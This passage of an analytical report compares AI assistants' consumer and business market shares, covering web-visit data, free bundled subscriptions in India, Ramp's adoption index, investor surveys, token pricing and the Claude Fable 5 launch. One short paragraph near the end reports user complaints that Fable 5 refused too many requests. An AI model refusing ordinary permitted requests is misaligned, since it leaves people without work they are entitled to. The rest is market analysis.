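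*Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), by the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, argues for a ban on paid placement on the grounds that Google is using it to dominate AI just as it did in search. The group published it in August, when Gemini's share of web visits was already falling, and the share fell again in each of the next two months. A ban may still be justified, but Gemini's growth is weak evidence for it unless someone can show how much of that growth came through paid placements.

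### Free subscriptions in India

India is a large test of bundling, because three companies gave away paid plans there within four months in 2025. In July, the mobile operator Airtel began offering its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro. At the end of October, its larger rival Jio offered 18 months of Google's AI Pro plan, which includes Gemini, first to customers aged 18 to 25 and soon to everyone on its unlimited 5G plans. OpenAI responded without partnering with an operator, giving new and existing users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its low-cost plan, from 4 November.

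The first Perplexity subscriptions ended in July 2026 and the first ChatGPT ones in November, unless the companies extended these offers. The earliest Jio subscriptions run until spring 2027.

The web data show little sign that the operators' deals worked. In September 2026, Gemini had 20.2% of visits in India, compared with about 25.6% worldwide. ChatGPT had 64.1% in India and 57.4% worldwide, and Perplexity had 0.9% in both. Claude, which wasn't part of these three offers, had 11.7%.

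These visit figures could miss much of the effect, since people who get a subscription with their phone plan are likely to use an app. Gemini's and Perplexity's Indian shares might also have been lower without the deals. Renewals would be a better test than visits because they would show how many people pay once the free period ends.

### Can distribution beat a separate product?

The strongest argument for Google, Microsoft and Meta is that people who haven't yet chosen an assistant may use whatever is already on their phone, whereas early users went looking for ChatGPT. The OECD team found that the audience is also getting older.

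Older Americans also seem more likely to use assistants that come with other products. In Pew's survey, about half as many people aged 65 and over used Copilot as used ChatGPT. Among under-30s, the ratio was little more than a quarter. The pattern is similar for Meta AI.

Google also rarely has to win people back from OpenAI. According to The Next Web, 95% of ChatGPT's users still use Google. If the main assistants become equally good for everyday questions, many people may stop opening a separate app for something their search page already does. Agents could strengthen this effect, because Google and Microsoft already run the email, calendars and documents that agents need.

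But the success of some products without such distribution is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this argument. ChatGPT became the largest assistant without an operating system or office suite behind it. Claude's web visits grew by 536% in the year to October 2026, compared with 123% for Gemini. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's app had 63.7 million US users in May 2026 and Gemini's had 16.2 million, although that count may miss people who use Gemini through another Google app.

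Differences between countries also don't fit well with the idea that Android's defaults drive Gemini's use. Around 95% of smartphones in India run Android, but Gemini's share of web visits there is below its worldwide average. In Japan, where iPhones are more common than Android phones, its share is 35.5%. This comparison isn't decisive, because Android owners have less reason to visit Gemini's website.

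Gemini's recent decline is more direct counter-evidence. Its share fell in each of the four months after June 2026, from 28.6% to 24.7%, although Google could still distribute it through Android, Chrome, Search and Workspace. Rivals' growth explains part of the fall, but Gemini's visits also dropped by 9% between May and October. If they had stayed at the May level, its October share would have been about 26.5%, so lost visits account for nearly half of the fall.

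Some of those people may have moved to Gemini's apps, or Google may have changed the links that send people to its website. Google also did not release a new flagship model broadly to consumers in October, and limited early access to Gemini 4 mainly to cybersecurity specialists and partners. Anthropic released three models between 22 September and 7 October, and Claude's visits rose by 24% that month.

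## Business customers and what they spend

Claude gets about a fifth as many web visits as ChatGPT, but among US firms that use Ramp's payment software, more pay Anthropic than OpenAI. This doesn't necessarily make Anthropic the leader in the business market, because a different developer could lead in how much firms spend or in how much work they run on its models.

### Payers, spending and work

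Suppose a market has three developers (A, B and C) and two customers, a bakery chain and a software company. The bakery chain pays A $100 a month for help with rotas and emails. The software company also pays A $100, but it pays B $3,000 for difficult programming and C $800 for sorting customer messages. A charges $1 per million tokens, B charges $3 and C charges 20 cents.

| | Bakery chain pays | Software company pays | Adoption rate | Spend share | Token share |
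|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $100 | $100 | 100% | 5% | 4% |
| Developer B | nothing | $3,000 | 50% | 75% | 19% |
| Developer C | nothing | $800 | 50% | 20% | 77% |

A has the most customers, B earns the most, and C's model does the most work. Even if twenty more bakeries signed up with A at $100 each, A would still earn less than B.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers requests that applications send to AI developers through Vercel's service. In July 2026, Anthropic received 65% of the spending but processed 30% of the tokens, because its tokens cost 4.4 times as much as other developers' tokens on average. DeepSeek ranked second by tokens, with more than twice Google's volume.

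Token share is only a rough measure of work done, since a worse agent can use more tokens than a better one and complete fewer tasks.

### The Ramp AI Index

The most widely quoted adoption rates come from the Ramp AI Index. Ramp (2026) bases the index on card and bill payments by more than 85,000 US businesses, and identifies AI purchases from merchant names and the line items on receipts and bills. A business counts as an adopter in a given month if it made an AI purchase of any size.

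Ramp's customers aren't typical businesses. In September 2026, 55.9% of them paid for an AI product. In the US Census Bureau's representative survey of businesses, 19.8% used AI in early May, as Benaich points out. The different dates and questions explain some of the gap, and Ramp argues that surveys undercount AI use when their questions are unclear or adoption is rising quickly. But the Census figure includes firms that use only free tools, and Ramp's doesn't, so most of the gap probably reflects the kind of firm that chooses Ramp.

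When Ramp's figures are quoted elsewhere, it is easy to forget that they cover only its customers. The summary of FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the share that paid for AI in September as "more than half of all businesses". That is true of Ramp's customers, but probably not of American businesses overall.

The sample may also distort the ranking of developers. Ramp's data exclude free use and employees' personal accounts, and ChatGPT probably has more of both than Claude. According to Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026), the data also leave out large enterprises that manage their spending with other software. Large companies often negotiate contracts or buy models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so Ramp's data provide little information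 about them.

Anthropic first passed OpenAI in Ramp's index in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to AI Directory. Ramp changed its method that June "to better capture enterprise spend on OpenAI and Anthropic", as its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains. The table therefore contains two separate series.

| Month of payments | Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Any AI product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
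| November 2025 | Old | not given | 34.8% | 45% |
| April 2026 | Old | 34.4% | 32.3% | not given |
| May 2026 | New | 41.0% | 39.5% | not given |
| August 2026 | New | 43.5% | 39.5% | 55.2% |
| September 2026 | New | 43.8% | 40.6% | 55.9% |
| October 2026 | New | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% |

The November 2025 figures come from Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025), and the October 2026 figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026). Joining the two series would make it look as if OpenAI gained seven points between April and May, but Ramp's own comparison shows a fall of 0.1 points.

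The new method also makes it less certain when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. In the June edition, Ramp reported that Anthropic rose 2.5 points to 41% while OpenAI fell 0.1 points to 39.5%. If Ramp calculated both changes by the new method, the previous month's rates were 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, so OpenAI was ahead in April after all. Ramp nevertheless described Anthropic as "remaining the leader". Anthropic's lead since May is clearer, and by October it had grown to 4.2 points.

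Ramp revises its figures, so small monthly changes should be read with caution. It first published August rates of 43.8% for Anthropic and 39.8% for OpenAI, then lowered both by about 0.3 points, nearly as much as Anthropic's reported gain of 0.34 points for that month.

SpaceXAI's rate rose 2.2 points to 6.3% in October, which is too large a rise to dismiss this way, and Kharazian expects a three-way race. But many of its customers seem to be spending little so far, since the company took only 2.2% of token spending in Ramp's data for the week ending 23 October.

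Ramp's spending shares come from a smaller group of firms that use its tool for tracking token costs. Ramp says this group doesn't represent all AI spending on its platform, though the results point in a similar direction. Anthropic had 60.5% of the group's token spending that week, and OpenAI had 35.1%. Anthropic's share of tokens was 59.8%, and OpenAI's was 37.2%. Among Ramp's customers, Anthropic led on all three measures.

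Four weeks earlier, Anthropic's share of spending had been nine points lower, at 51.3%, which shows how unstable weekly shares are. Over the whole of October, spending on OpenAI grew faster than spending on Anthropic, by 2.1% compared with 0.5%. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026), the newest edition of the index, reports that in November spending on Anthropic rose by 5.5% and spending on OpenAI fell by 6.2%, but it gives no new adoption rates for either.

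Kharazian says he owns no stock in any AI company. Ramp sells software for controlling AI costs, which gives it a reason to draw attention to high bills but no obvious reason to favour one developer.

### How bundling hides Google

Ramp's current list of adoption rates by developer includes DeepSeek and Mistral, each at 0.3% of firms or less, but not Google. Google's rate is hard to measure, partly because firms often get Gemini as part of another product.

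Suppose an accountancy firm pays for Google Workspace, which gives its 50 employees email, documents and Gemini. The bill has a single line for Workspace, so an analyst can't tell from it whether anyone uses Gemini. Counting every Workspace customer as a Gemini customer would include firms where nobody has opened it, while counting none would miss firms that use it all day. Gemini can be just as hard to spot in a Google Cloud bill that also covers storage and computing.

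Researchers can ask companies directly what they use, but Gemini's use is hard to measure this way too. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 68% of enterprises running AI in production used "Google Cloud or Gemini", compared with 41% for OpenAI. A company that runs Claude on Google's cloud could truthfully choose the Google option, so the 68% may overstate Gemini's use as badly as payment records understate it.

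Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a July survey of 3,003 US managers and executives, found that Microsoft's Copilot had the widest adoption in large enterprises. However, Ramp's adoption table does not list Copilot separately.

Bundling also affects what companies buy. If a company's office contract includes Gemini, trying it adds nothing to the bill, while 50 seats of a rival product at $20 a month each would add $12,000 a year. The rival has to be worth at least that much more to the company than Gemini, and enough to justify a security review and a new supplier contract as well.

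But bundling doesn't explain all of Google's weakness in spending data. Ramp's token tool imports bills from the AI providers that a firm connects, so it can record Gemini use billed by the token. Google had just 1.9% of spending in that tool's data in late October. Ramp also reports that the share of usage from cached tokens, which are text a model can reuse from an earlier request, is less than half as large for Google as for its peers. Agents reuse a lot of text, so this suggests that businesses on Ramp use Gemini less for agents.

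### Two investors, two leaders

Surveys by two venture capital firms in the winter of 2025–26 disagreed about which developer came first. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, ranked Anthropic first in its report *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), while Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenAI, ranked OpenAI first in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). Both reports disclose the investment.

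| | Menlo Ventures | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Survey of 7–25 November 2025 | Published 30 January 2026 |
| Respondents | 495 US decision-makers at companies using AI | 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000 |
| Size of company | Both enterprises and start-ups | At least $500 million in annual revenue |
| Measure | Estimated spending on model APIs | Reported share of spending on models |
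| OpenAI | 27% | about 56% |
| Anthropic | 40% | behind OpenAI |
| Google | 21% | behind OpenAI |

Menlo estimated spending indirectly, by asking respondents what share of their AI workloads used each model, weighting the answers by the scale of each company's applications, and checking the results against published finances. Outsiders can't reproduce the weighting, which matters a lot because one large application can count for more than dozens of small ones.

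Andreessen Horowitz excluded AI coding start-ups from its survey. Some of these companies buy huge numbers of tokens and resell them in their own products, and many of those tokens came from Anthropic. Respondents were drawn from a vendor's database, not a random sample, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may over-represent companies that are further ahead with AI.

Both estimates could be right about their own populations. Suppose large companies account for 40% of API spending and spend 56% of their budgets on OpenAI and 18% on Anthropic, while start-ups account for the other 60% and spend 8% of theirs on OpenAI and 55% on Anthropic. OpenAI would then have 27% of the whole market and Anthropic 40%, which matches Menlo's result. These splits are invented, and they require start-ups to outspend large companies on APIs. That is conceivable, but neither survey shows it.

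Each firm picked a population or method that favoured the company it partly owns. Their investments are a reason to check those choices, but don't prove that either result is wrong. A survey by Enterprise Technology Research offers a partial check. In March 2026, 56% of about 500 respondents used OpenAI's models and planned to continue, compared with 48% for Claude and 40% for Gemini, according to SaaStr, which took the figures from the *Wall Street Journal*. Claude had been at 21% a year earlier. The 56% is the share of companies using OpenAI, which is not what Andreessen Horowitz's similar figure measures.

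Both investor surveys are now out of date. Menlo Ventures' series shows how quickly the market moved. Its mid-2025 figures, from the *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), describe enterprise usage, while the later ones are estimates of API spending.

| | 2023 | Mid-2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% | 31% |
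| Google | 7% | 20% | 21% | 9% |

The latest column comes from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), for which Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers between 8 and 26 September, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Ramp has no known stake in either company, and its token data for October also showed Anthropic well ahead of OpenAI and Google far behind. Menlo's ranking is therefore less likely to reflect its investment, at least for US firms that buy by the token.

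OpenAI lost its lead early in this series, but its share has grown slightly since mid-2025. Anthropic's share gains in 2026 came mostly from Google and smaller developers.

### How each company sells to businesses

Anthropic concentrated on selling to businesses while OpenAI built its brand and sold to consumers, according to Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*. Anthropic's business success started with programming. Tully and colleagues trace the breakthrough to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in June 2024. Coding tools such as Cursor offered the model as soon as it came out, so Anthropic earned money from programmers who had never signed up with the company. In 2025 Anthropic began selling its own agent, Claude Code. By November it had an estimated 54% of the market for models used in coding, up from 42% six months earlier, while OpenAI had 21%.

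Programming was a good place to start because programmers can check code by running it. This lets firms judge a model quickly and lets an agent use test results to correct itself. Programmers' time is also expensive, so a tool that saves an hour a day can justify a large bill. And programmers often choose their own tools. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications begins with individual users, compared with 7% for traditional software.

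Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses were spending on AI coding at an annual rate of $34 billion by September 2026, compared with an estimated $4 billion for 2025. Agents sold by the AI developers themselves account for $24 billion of the 2026 figure.

Anthropic then took the same approach to office work with Claude Cowork. There is less evidence that this has worked. Legal advice and marketing plans have no equivalent of a software test that fails when the work is wrong, and in Ramp's data most spending still comes from engineering departments.

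OpenAI, by contrast, started with consumers. Employees already knew ChatGPT, so employers that bought seats had little need to explain or promote it. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, OpenAI led in general-purpose chatbots, searching a company's own documents, and customer support, which were among the first uses large companies adopted. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis.

OpenAI has since competed for Anthropic's strongest market with Codex and better coding models. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged that GPT-5.5 had brought OpenAI level with the best and was better than any other model at some tasks. It had used Anthropic's Opus as its main model for six months before adding GPT-5.5 to its daily work. OpenAI has also competed on price. In Ramp's data, the average price of OpenAI's tokens fell from $0.80 per million in late September 2026 to $0.46 four weeks later,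 while Anthropic's fell from $0.73 to $0.61.

Google sells AI through products that companies already buy from it. In October 2026, it added agents to Workspace (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*). Google also sells Claude, so losing a sale to Anthropic can cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. Wang and colleagues found Gemini strong across a wide range of uses, with coding the one notable exception.

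That exception may explain much of Google's fall in Menlo's series. A developer that sells little for coding will lose share of total spending when coding grows eightfold, even if every other part of its business is growing. Menlo's API figures also leave out Workspace, where Google's approach should work best.

Large companies prefer existing suppliers. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, 65% said they would rather use an established supplier's AI product when one was available, because of trust, easier purchasing and links to their existing systems. Microsoft 365 Copilot led in workplace chat, and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot led in coding applications. Anthropic could lead in coding models at the same time, as it did, because a company that sells an application may use another developer's model.

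### A few heavy spenders

About 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from firms in Ramp's data, according to Kharazian. If a developer had 1,000 customers and $100 of revenue split this way, ten customers would pay $8 each and the other 990 about two cents. One large customer would bring in as much revenue as about 400 small ones, so an adoption rate could rise by several points with almost no effect on revenue.

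Most of the heavy spenders are venture-backed start-ups in technology, finance and technical services. Ramp also ranks firms by AI spending per employee. In October 2026, the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee per month, while the median across all firms paying for AI was $16.32.

Figures for the top 1% are volatile. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that their spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205, and offered this as one sign of trouble for AI companies. Late transactions then raised Ramp's August figure to $8,568, turning the reported fall into an apparent rise from the original July figure.

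Spending is concentrated within firms as well. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, possibly because firms were running more chatbots. That growth is good for developers who want to expand beyond coding, but Kharazian expects those chatbots to use cheaper, faster models, which bring in less revenue per token. Stevens (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that businesses' token use follows the working week, so people still seem to direct most of the work that agents do.

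### Why spending lags behind use

The average price that firms on Ramp paid for a million tokens fell by 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. By late October it was $0.56. This average is the amount spent divided by the number of tokens, so it falls when developers cut their list prices or when customers move to cheaper models.

After a 41% fall in price, customers have to use 69% more tokens for spending to stay the same (1 ÷ 0.59 = 1.69). Use has grown slightly faster than needed to offset falling prices. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, token volume on Ramp rose by 37.1% and spending by 8.9%.

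Ramp has given two accounts of the fall. In September it emphasized cheaper models, noting that expensive frontier models had dropped from 53% of tokens in August to 45% and that some firms had made cheaper models the company-wide default. In December, Kharazian argued that price cuts explained the fall better. He found that frontier models, which he defines as costing more than $15 per million output tokens, make up 25.2% of a firm's AI spending just after it first spends $100 in a month, and 64% by its twenty-first month. Both findings can be true if firms move to better models as they gain experience but use cheap ones for routine jobs with large token counts.

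Firms have a reason to pay more for a better model, because they care about the cost of finished work. PitchBook (2026) expresses this as

cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × expected number of attempts.

A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, if attempts are independent. PitchBook's typical agent task uses 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens, which would cost $0.48 at Opus 5.5's list prices. A model at a quarter of the price would cost $0.12 per attempt.

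By this formula, the cheap model is still cheaper if it needs three tries, which cost $0.36 in total. It would have to need more than four to stop being cheaper, although PitchBook says three is enough. Staff time changes the answer. If a programmer earning $60 an hour spends five minutes finding and dealing with each failure, the two failures before a successful third try add $10 in wages, and the token bill hardly matters. PitchBook adds that a model that misreads a task once will often misread it again, so the cheap model may need more tries than 1/p suggests.

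This helps explain why open-weight models have a much larger share of use than of spending. Menlo Ventures found that they handled 19% of US enterprises' tokens in September 2026 but received 4% of spending. Open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed models about $0.70, according to 岳's report. On Ramp, open-weight models received 1% of spending, though that figure excludes firms that run the models on their own computers. Kharazian compares them to budget airlines, whose main effect is to limit what larger rivals can charge.

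### How firmly are firms tied to one developer?

Ramp's adoption rates show that businesses commonly pay more than one AI developer. In October 2026, 44.8% of firms paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, which adds up to 85.4%. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is at least half of the firms that paid for AI, and at least 64% of Anthropic's customers.

Large companies also divide their work among several suppliers. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, 81% used or were testing three or more families of models. Less than a year earlier, the figure was 68%. Ramp found that the heaviest spenders use several suppliers too, and concluded that there was "no vendor lock-in".

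A firm can pay two developers and still find it hard to move its most important work from one to the other. Suppose a company uses ChatGPT for general questions and has built its customer service agent on Claude. It could cancel the ChatGPT seats in a few minutes, but moving the agent would mean rewriting its instructions, reconnecting it to the order system, and retesting how it handles refunds and angry customers.

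A simple API connection is much easier to change. Services such as OpenRouter let a developer send the same request to models from many companies, so switching models can be as simple as changing a name in the code. Spending on OpenRouter shifts quickly. Marshall reports that in the week of 7 September 2026, its customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. Ramp's adoption rates barely moved in September, but its weekly spending shares swung by nine points between late September and late October. Firms seem to keep paying both developers and shift work between them.

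An a16z study of OpenRouter usage found that when a new model makes something possible for the first time, users switch to it and don't switch back. This would give an advantage to whichever developer first makes a task work, as Anthropic did with much of coding. But those early customers can still leave when another developer makes the next breakthrough, and even satisfied users of the leading coding model keep testing others, as SemiAnalysis did when it added GPT-5.5.

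Wang and colleagues found that 75% of Anthropic's customers were using its recent Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 models in production, while many of OpenAI's older customers still used earlier models that worked "well enough". They argue that switching costs are rising, which helps whichever developer a company adopted first. The survey didn't measure these costs, and Wang and colleagues are investors in OpenAI, so they stand to gain if they are right.

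Firms could find a developer's agent platform harder to replace than its models. The platform controls which steps an agent takes, which systems it can access and what happens when something fails. In VentureBeat's August 2026 survey of organisations with at least 100 employees, 33% of the 162 that named a main platform chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. Of those using OpenAI's platform, 69% had made it their main one, compared with 38% for Anthropic's.

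The order of those platforms is unreliable, since Microsoft ranked first in the same survey in spring, Anthropic in June and Microsoft again in July as the mix of respondents changed. Buyers' worries may be more informative. When VentureBeat asked respondents about letting a model developer control their agents, 28% said their main concern was a lack of flexibility across models and tools, and another 16% said it was being locked in to one supplier. A third of respondents expected to combine a developer's platform with outside software by the end of 2026, which would leave them some room to change models.

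## Online enthusiasm and what people go on to use

Online enthusiasm is the attention and praise a new model gets in posts, rankings and download charts, usually before many people have used it. Researchers can count it in several ways, but people can add to any of these counts without paying for the model or using it more than once.

| Measure | What a person does | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
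| Posts and mentions | Writes about the model | Whether the writer uses it, and everyone who uses it without posting |
| Download rank | Installs the app | How many people installed it, and whether they opened it again |
| Leaderboard votes | Picks the better of two models' answers | Price, stored data and defaults |
| Launch-week traffic | Visits the site | Whether the visitor comes back |

Repeated use means returning to an assistant in later weeks, not just opening it once to try it. Many people use an assistant this way for years without paying.

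Download charts are easy to misread because they rank apps mainly by recent installs. ChatGPT's existing users don't have to install it again, so an app with far fewer users can outrank it.

App rankings can also differ between charts. On 2 March 2026, Claude was first in Apple's App Store but fifth on Google Play, where ChatGPT was second (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Yet Sensor Tower estimated that Claude was the most popular app across all US phones that day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

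ChatGPT was facing a boycott at the time. Its one-star reviews in Apple's store rose 775% on one Saturday, and 9to5Mac reported that uninstalls rose 295% within days. These percentages mean little without a starting level. If 0.1% of users normally delete an app each day, a 295% increase raises that to about 0.4%. ChatGPT's monthly web visits stayed within their usual range that spring.

### Why enthusiasm and use diverge

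Probably only a small fraction of chatbot users ever post about models. Those who do are often programmers, who test each release on problems that most people never have.

Engineering teams account for most of the AI spending in Ramp's data, so programmers' posts may be a better guide to what businesses will buy than to what the public will use.

People are also more likely to post about a model that does something surprising than about an older one that drafts routine emails correctly. Posting therefore tends to peak at launch, before anyone can know whether they will still be using the model in six months.

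Demonstrations leave out much of what determines whether people use a model. A video of a model building a game in one attempt doesn't show what the tokens cost, whether the viewer's employer would let the model process customer records, or which assistant is already on the viewer's phone. Some products, such as Copilot and Meta AI, gain users by being the default, despite little enthusiasm for them.

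Enthusiasm can also inflate usage figures for a while. In spring 2026, some companies tracked how many tokens their employees used, and trying to use as many as possible became known as "tokenmaxxing". Spending data doesn't distinguish tokens used to climb a leaderboard from tokens used for useful work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Meta scrapped their internal leaderboards in May.

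Nobody seems to have published a study comparing how often people mention each assistant online with how much they later use it. Such a study would need weekly counts of posts and returning users for the same products, across enough launches to include those now largely forgotten. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's polling during Claude's rise in March 2026, which measured use but not posts. Most of the evidence therefore comes from individual cases, and the best-known cases tend to be the most dramatic.

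### DeepSeek, Grok and Perplexity

DeepSeek's chatbot attracted a great deal of attention but lost most of the use that came with it. Its share of web visits fell from 12.1% in February 2025, soon after its app topped Apple's US chart, to 3.5% in October 2026. Most of the Americans who downloaded the app during that surge didn't keep using it. In September 2026, the United States supplied only 5.5% of its web visits, compared with 44.5% from China and 10.9% from Russia, according to Momentic.

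The excitement about DeepSeek in early 2025 was a poor guide to later use of its chatbot, but interest in its models, which are cheap, lasted longer. Similarweb's figures for deepseek.com leave out the use of its open-weight models through other companies, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*. On Vercel's service for software developers, DeepSeek ranked second by tokens in July 2026.

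Grok's decline was less steep than its reported shares suggest, because they measure different things. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports Apptopia's estimate that Grok's app share rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to January 2026. 9to5Mac describes Apptopia's figure as a share of daily US users, while Grok's 1.9% share in October was of web visits worldwide.

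Grok's share of web visits fell from 3.5% in January to 1.9% in October. Its visits peaked at 326 million in March, then fell by more than a third to 204 million, the same level as a year earlier. These figures exclude people who use Grok inside X.

Similarweb data for November 2025, reported by AIGazine, was an early hint that many people were only trying Grok. A larger share of its visitors were new than at ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity. Similarweb counts people as new if they haven't visited for at least three months. A high share can mean that a product is growing quickly or that few people come back. Grok's record fits both, since its visits rose until March and then fell.

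Perplexity's decline is harder to attribute to people who tried it once and didn't return. Some professionals admired it, and in February 2026 about 66% of visitors to its website were returning, nearly the same share as Gemini's. Yet its visits fell every month after March, and in October were 60% lower than a year earlier.

A high proportion of returning visitors can be a bad sign. Suppose a site has 60 returning visitors and 40 new ones in one month, then 50 returning and 10 new the next. The returning share has risen from 60% to 83%, although the site has lost 40% of its audience. Some of Perplexity's lost visits may have moved to its app or to its Comet browser, which Similarweb's web figures exclude.

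### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, its largest and most expensive model, in early June 2026. Within days the US government ordered the company to block access for foreigners, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone until 1 July, according to Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* called Fable 5 "the best AI model to ever hit the market". But in the month after its return, the model made up only 6% of the tokens that firms bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, made up 25% of the tokens firms bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on its models.

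These percentages exaggerate the gap between the two models because they are shares of different totals. Ramp also found that Fable brought in about 75% as much money as Sol in July, whereas the percentages alone suggest about half. For all three figures to be right, firms must have spent about 1.5 times as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's (0.75 × 23 ÷ 11.4).

Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about twice as much as Sol, OpenAI's best model. Firms paid 1.9 times Anthropic's average price per token for Fable, but slightly less than OpenAI's average for Sol. These ratios were calculated by dividing each model's share of spending on its developer's models by its share of the tokens used.

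This example shows when the higher price is worth paying. PitchBook's typical agent task costs $1.20 on Fable and $0.60 on a model at half the price. The example assumes each failed attempt also takes $5 of a programmer's time, and the success rates below are invented.

| | Success rate | Tokens | Staff time | Total per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, Fable 5 | 90% | $1.33 | $0.56 | $1.89 |
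| Hard task, half-price model | 80% | $0.75 | $1.25 | $2.00 |
| Routine task, Fable 5 | 99% | $1.21 | $0.05 | $1.26 |
| Routine task, half-price model | 98% | $0.61 | $0.10 | $0.71 |

Fable is better at both tasks. It is slightly cheaper for the hard one but costs 77% more for the routine one. A firm could agree with every enthusiastic post about Fable and still use it for only a small part of its work. Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested in Anthropic, similarly told the *Financial Times*, "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier."

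The alternatives were also good, and some were Anthropic's own. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, copied Ramp's breakdown of July spending by model, with Opus 4.8 at 28.0%, Fable 5 at 8.0% and Opus 5 at 3.5%. He describes these as shares of spending on Anthropic's models, but the ten he lists total only 63%, so they are probably shares of spending on all developers' models. If so, Opus 4.8 had 44% of spending on Anthropic's models and Fable 5 had about 13%, which is close to Ramp's 11.4%.

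Opus 5 came out on 24 July, so its 3.5% came from eight days of spending. If spending was even through the month, Opus 5 accounted for more than a fifth of Anthropic's total on those days. Firms were willing to adopt a new model quickly when it cost less.

Some businesses have agreements under which an AI developer deletes their data as soon as it has processed a request. Anthropic didn't offer this for Fable 5 and kept all of the model's traffic for 30 days. The company acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many firms in regulated industries found the model difficult to use for that reason. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model.

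Kharazian blamed the rule on requirements imposed by the Trump administration, according to Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Anthropic describes the rule as its own policy. It says it introduced the rule because the most sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, and a system that checks each exchange and then deletes it can't detect this. Anthropic had little reason to take the blame falsely, because the rule annoyed its customers.

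Retention probably explains less of Ramp's figure than price does, because it matters most to banks, hospitals and law firms, and the firms in Ramp's token data are mostly the kind that worry less about it.

Hammond and Gizmodo attribute the 11% figure to data from 70,000 businesses, and Gizmodo describes it as a share of Anthropic's revenue from enterprise clients. Ramp explains that the figure comes from the firms in its token data. Those firms lean more towards technology than its usual sample, so Ramp expects Fable's share among businesses in general to be even lower.

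The model's safeguards may have put some people off too. Within hours of the launch, early users complained online that Fable refused too many requests and cost too much. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says the model could pass questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said happened in under 5% of sessions. Those handoffs would lower Fable's token count only slightly. However, the complaints about price predicted business use better than the praise did.

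Fable was still at about 11% in late August, and Hammond reported that investors and analysts by then considered politics less important than price and performance. The earlier withdrawal could have caused a slow start by making firms hesitate to rely on the model, but it seems less likely to explain the late-August figure.

Even so, Fable wasn't a commercial failure. If Ramp's firms were typical, Fable would have been bringing in about $7 billion a year in July, or 11% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion.

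Anthropic changed course in September with Fable 5.1, which kept the same base price but cost 75% less for text the model had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable without the 30-day rule while it built a system to store the data in their own cloud accounts.

Businesses were still paying for top models in October, when Opus, Fable, Sol and OpenAI's Astra together took 69.5% of their spending, up from 67.7% in September, according to Kharazian. Frontier models had made up only 45% of tokens in early September, so firms were using cheaper models for more than half of the volume even though most of their money went to expensive ones.

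However, Kharazian's "frontier" total doesn't separate Opus 5.5 from Fable, even though Opus 5.5's output tokens cost $20 per million, less than half of Fable's price. The total shows that firms will pay for very good models, but not how many will pay for the best one or whether September's changes helped Fable.

### What came before Claude's two jumps

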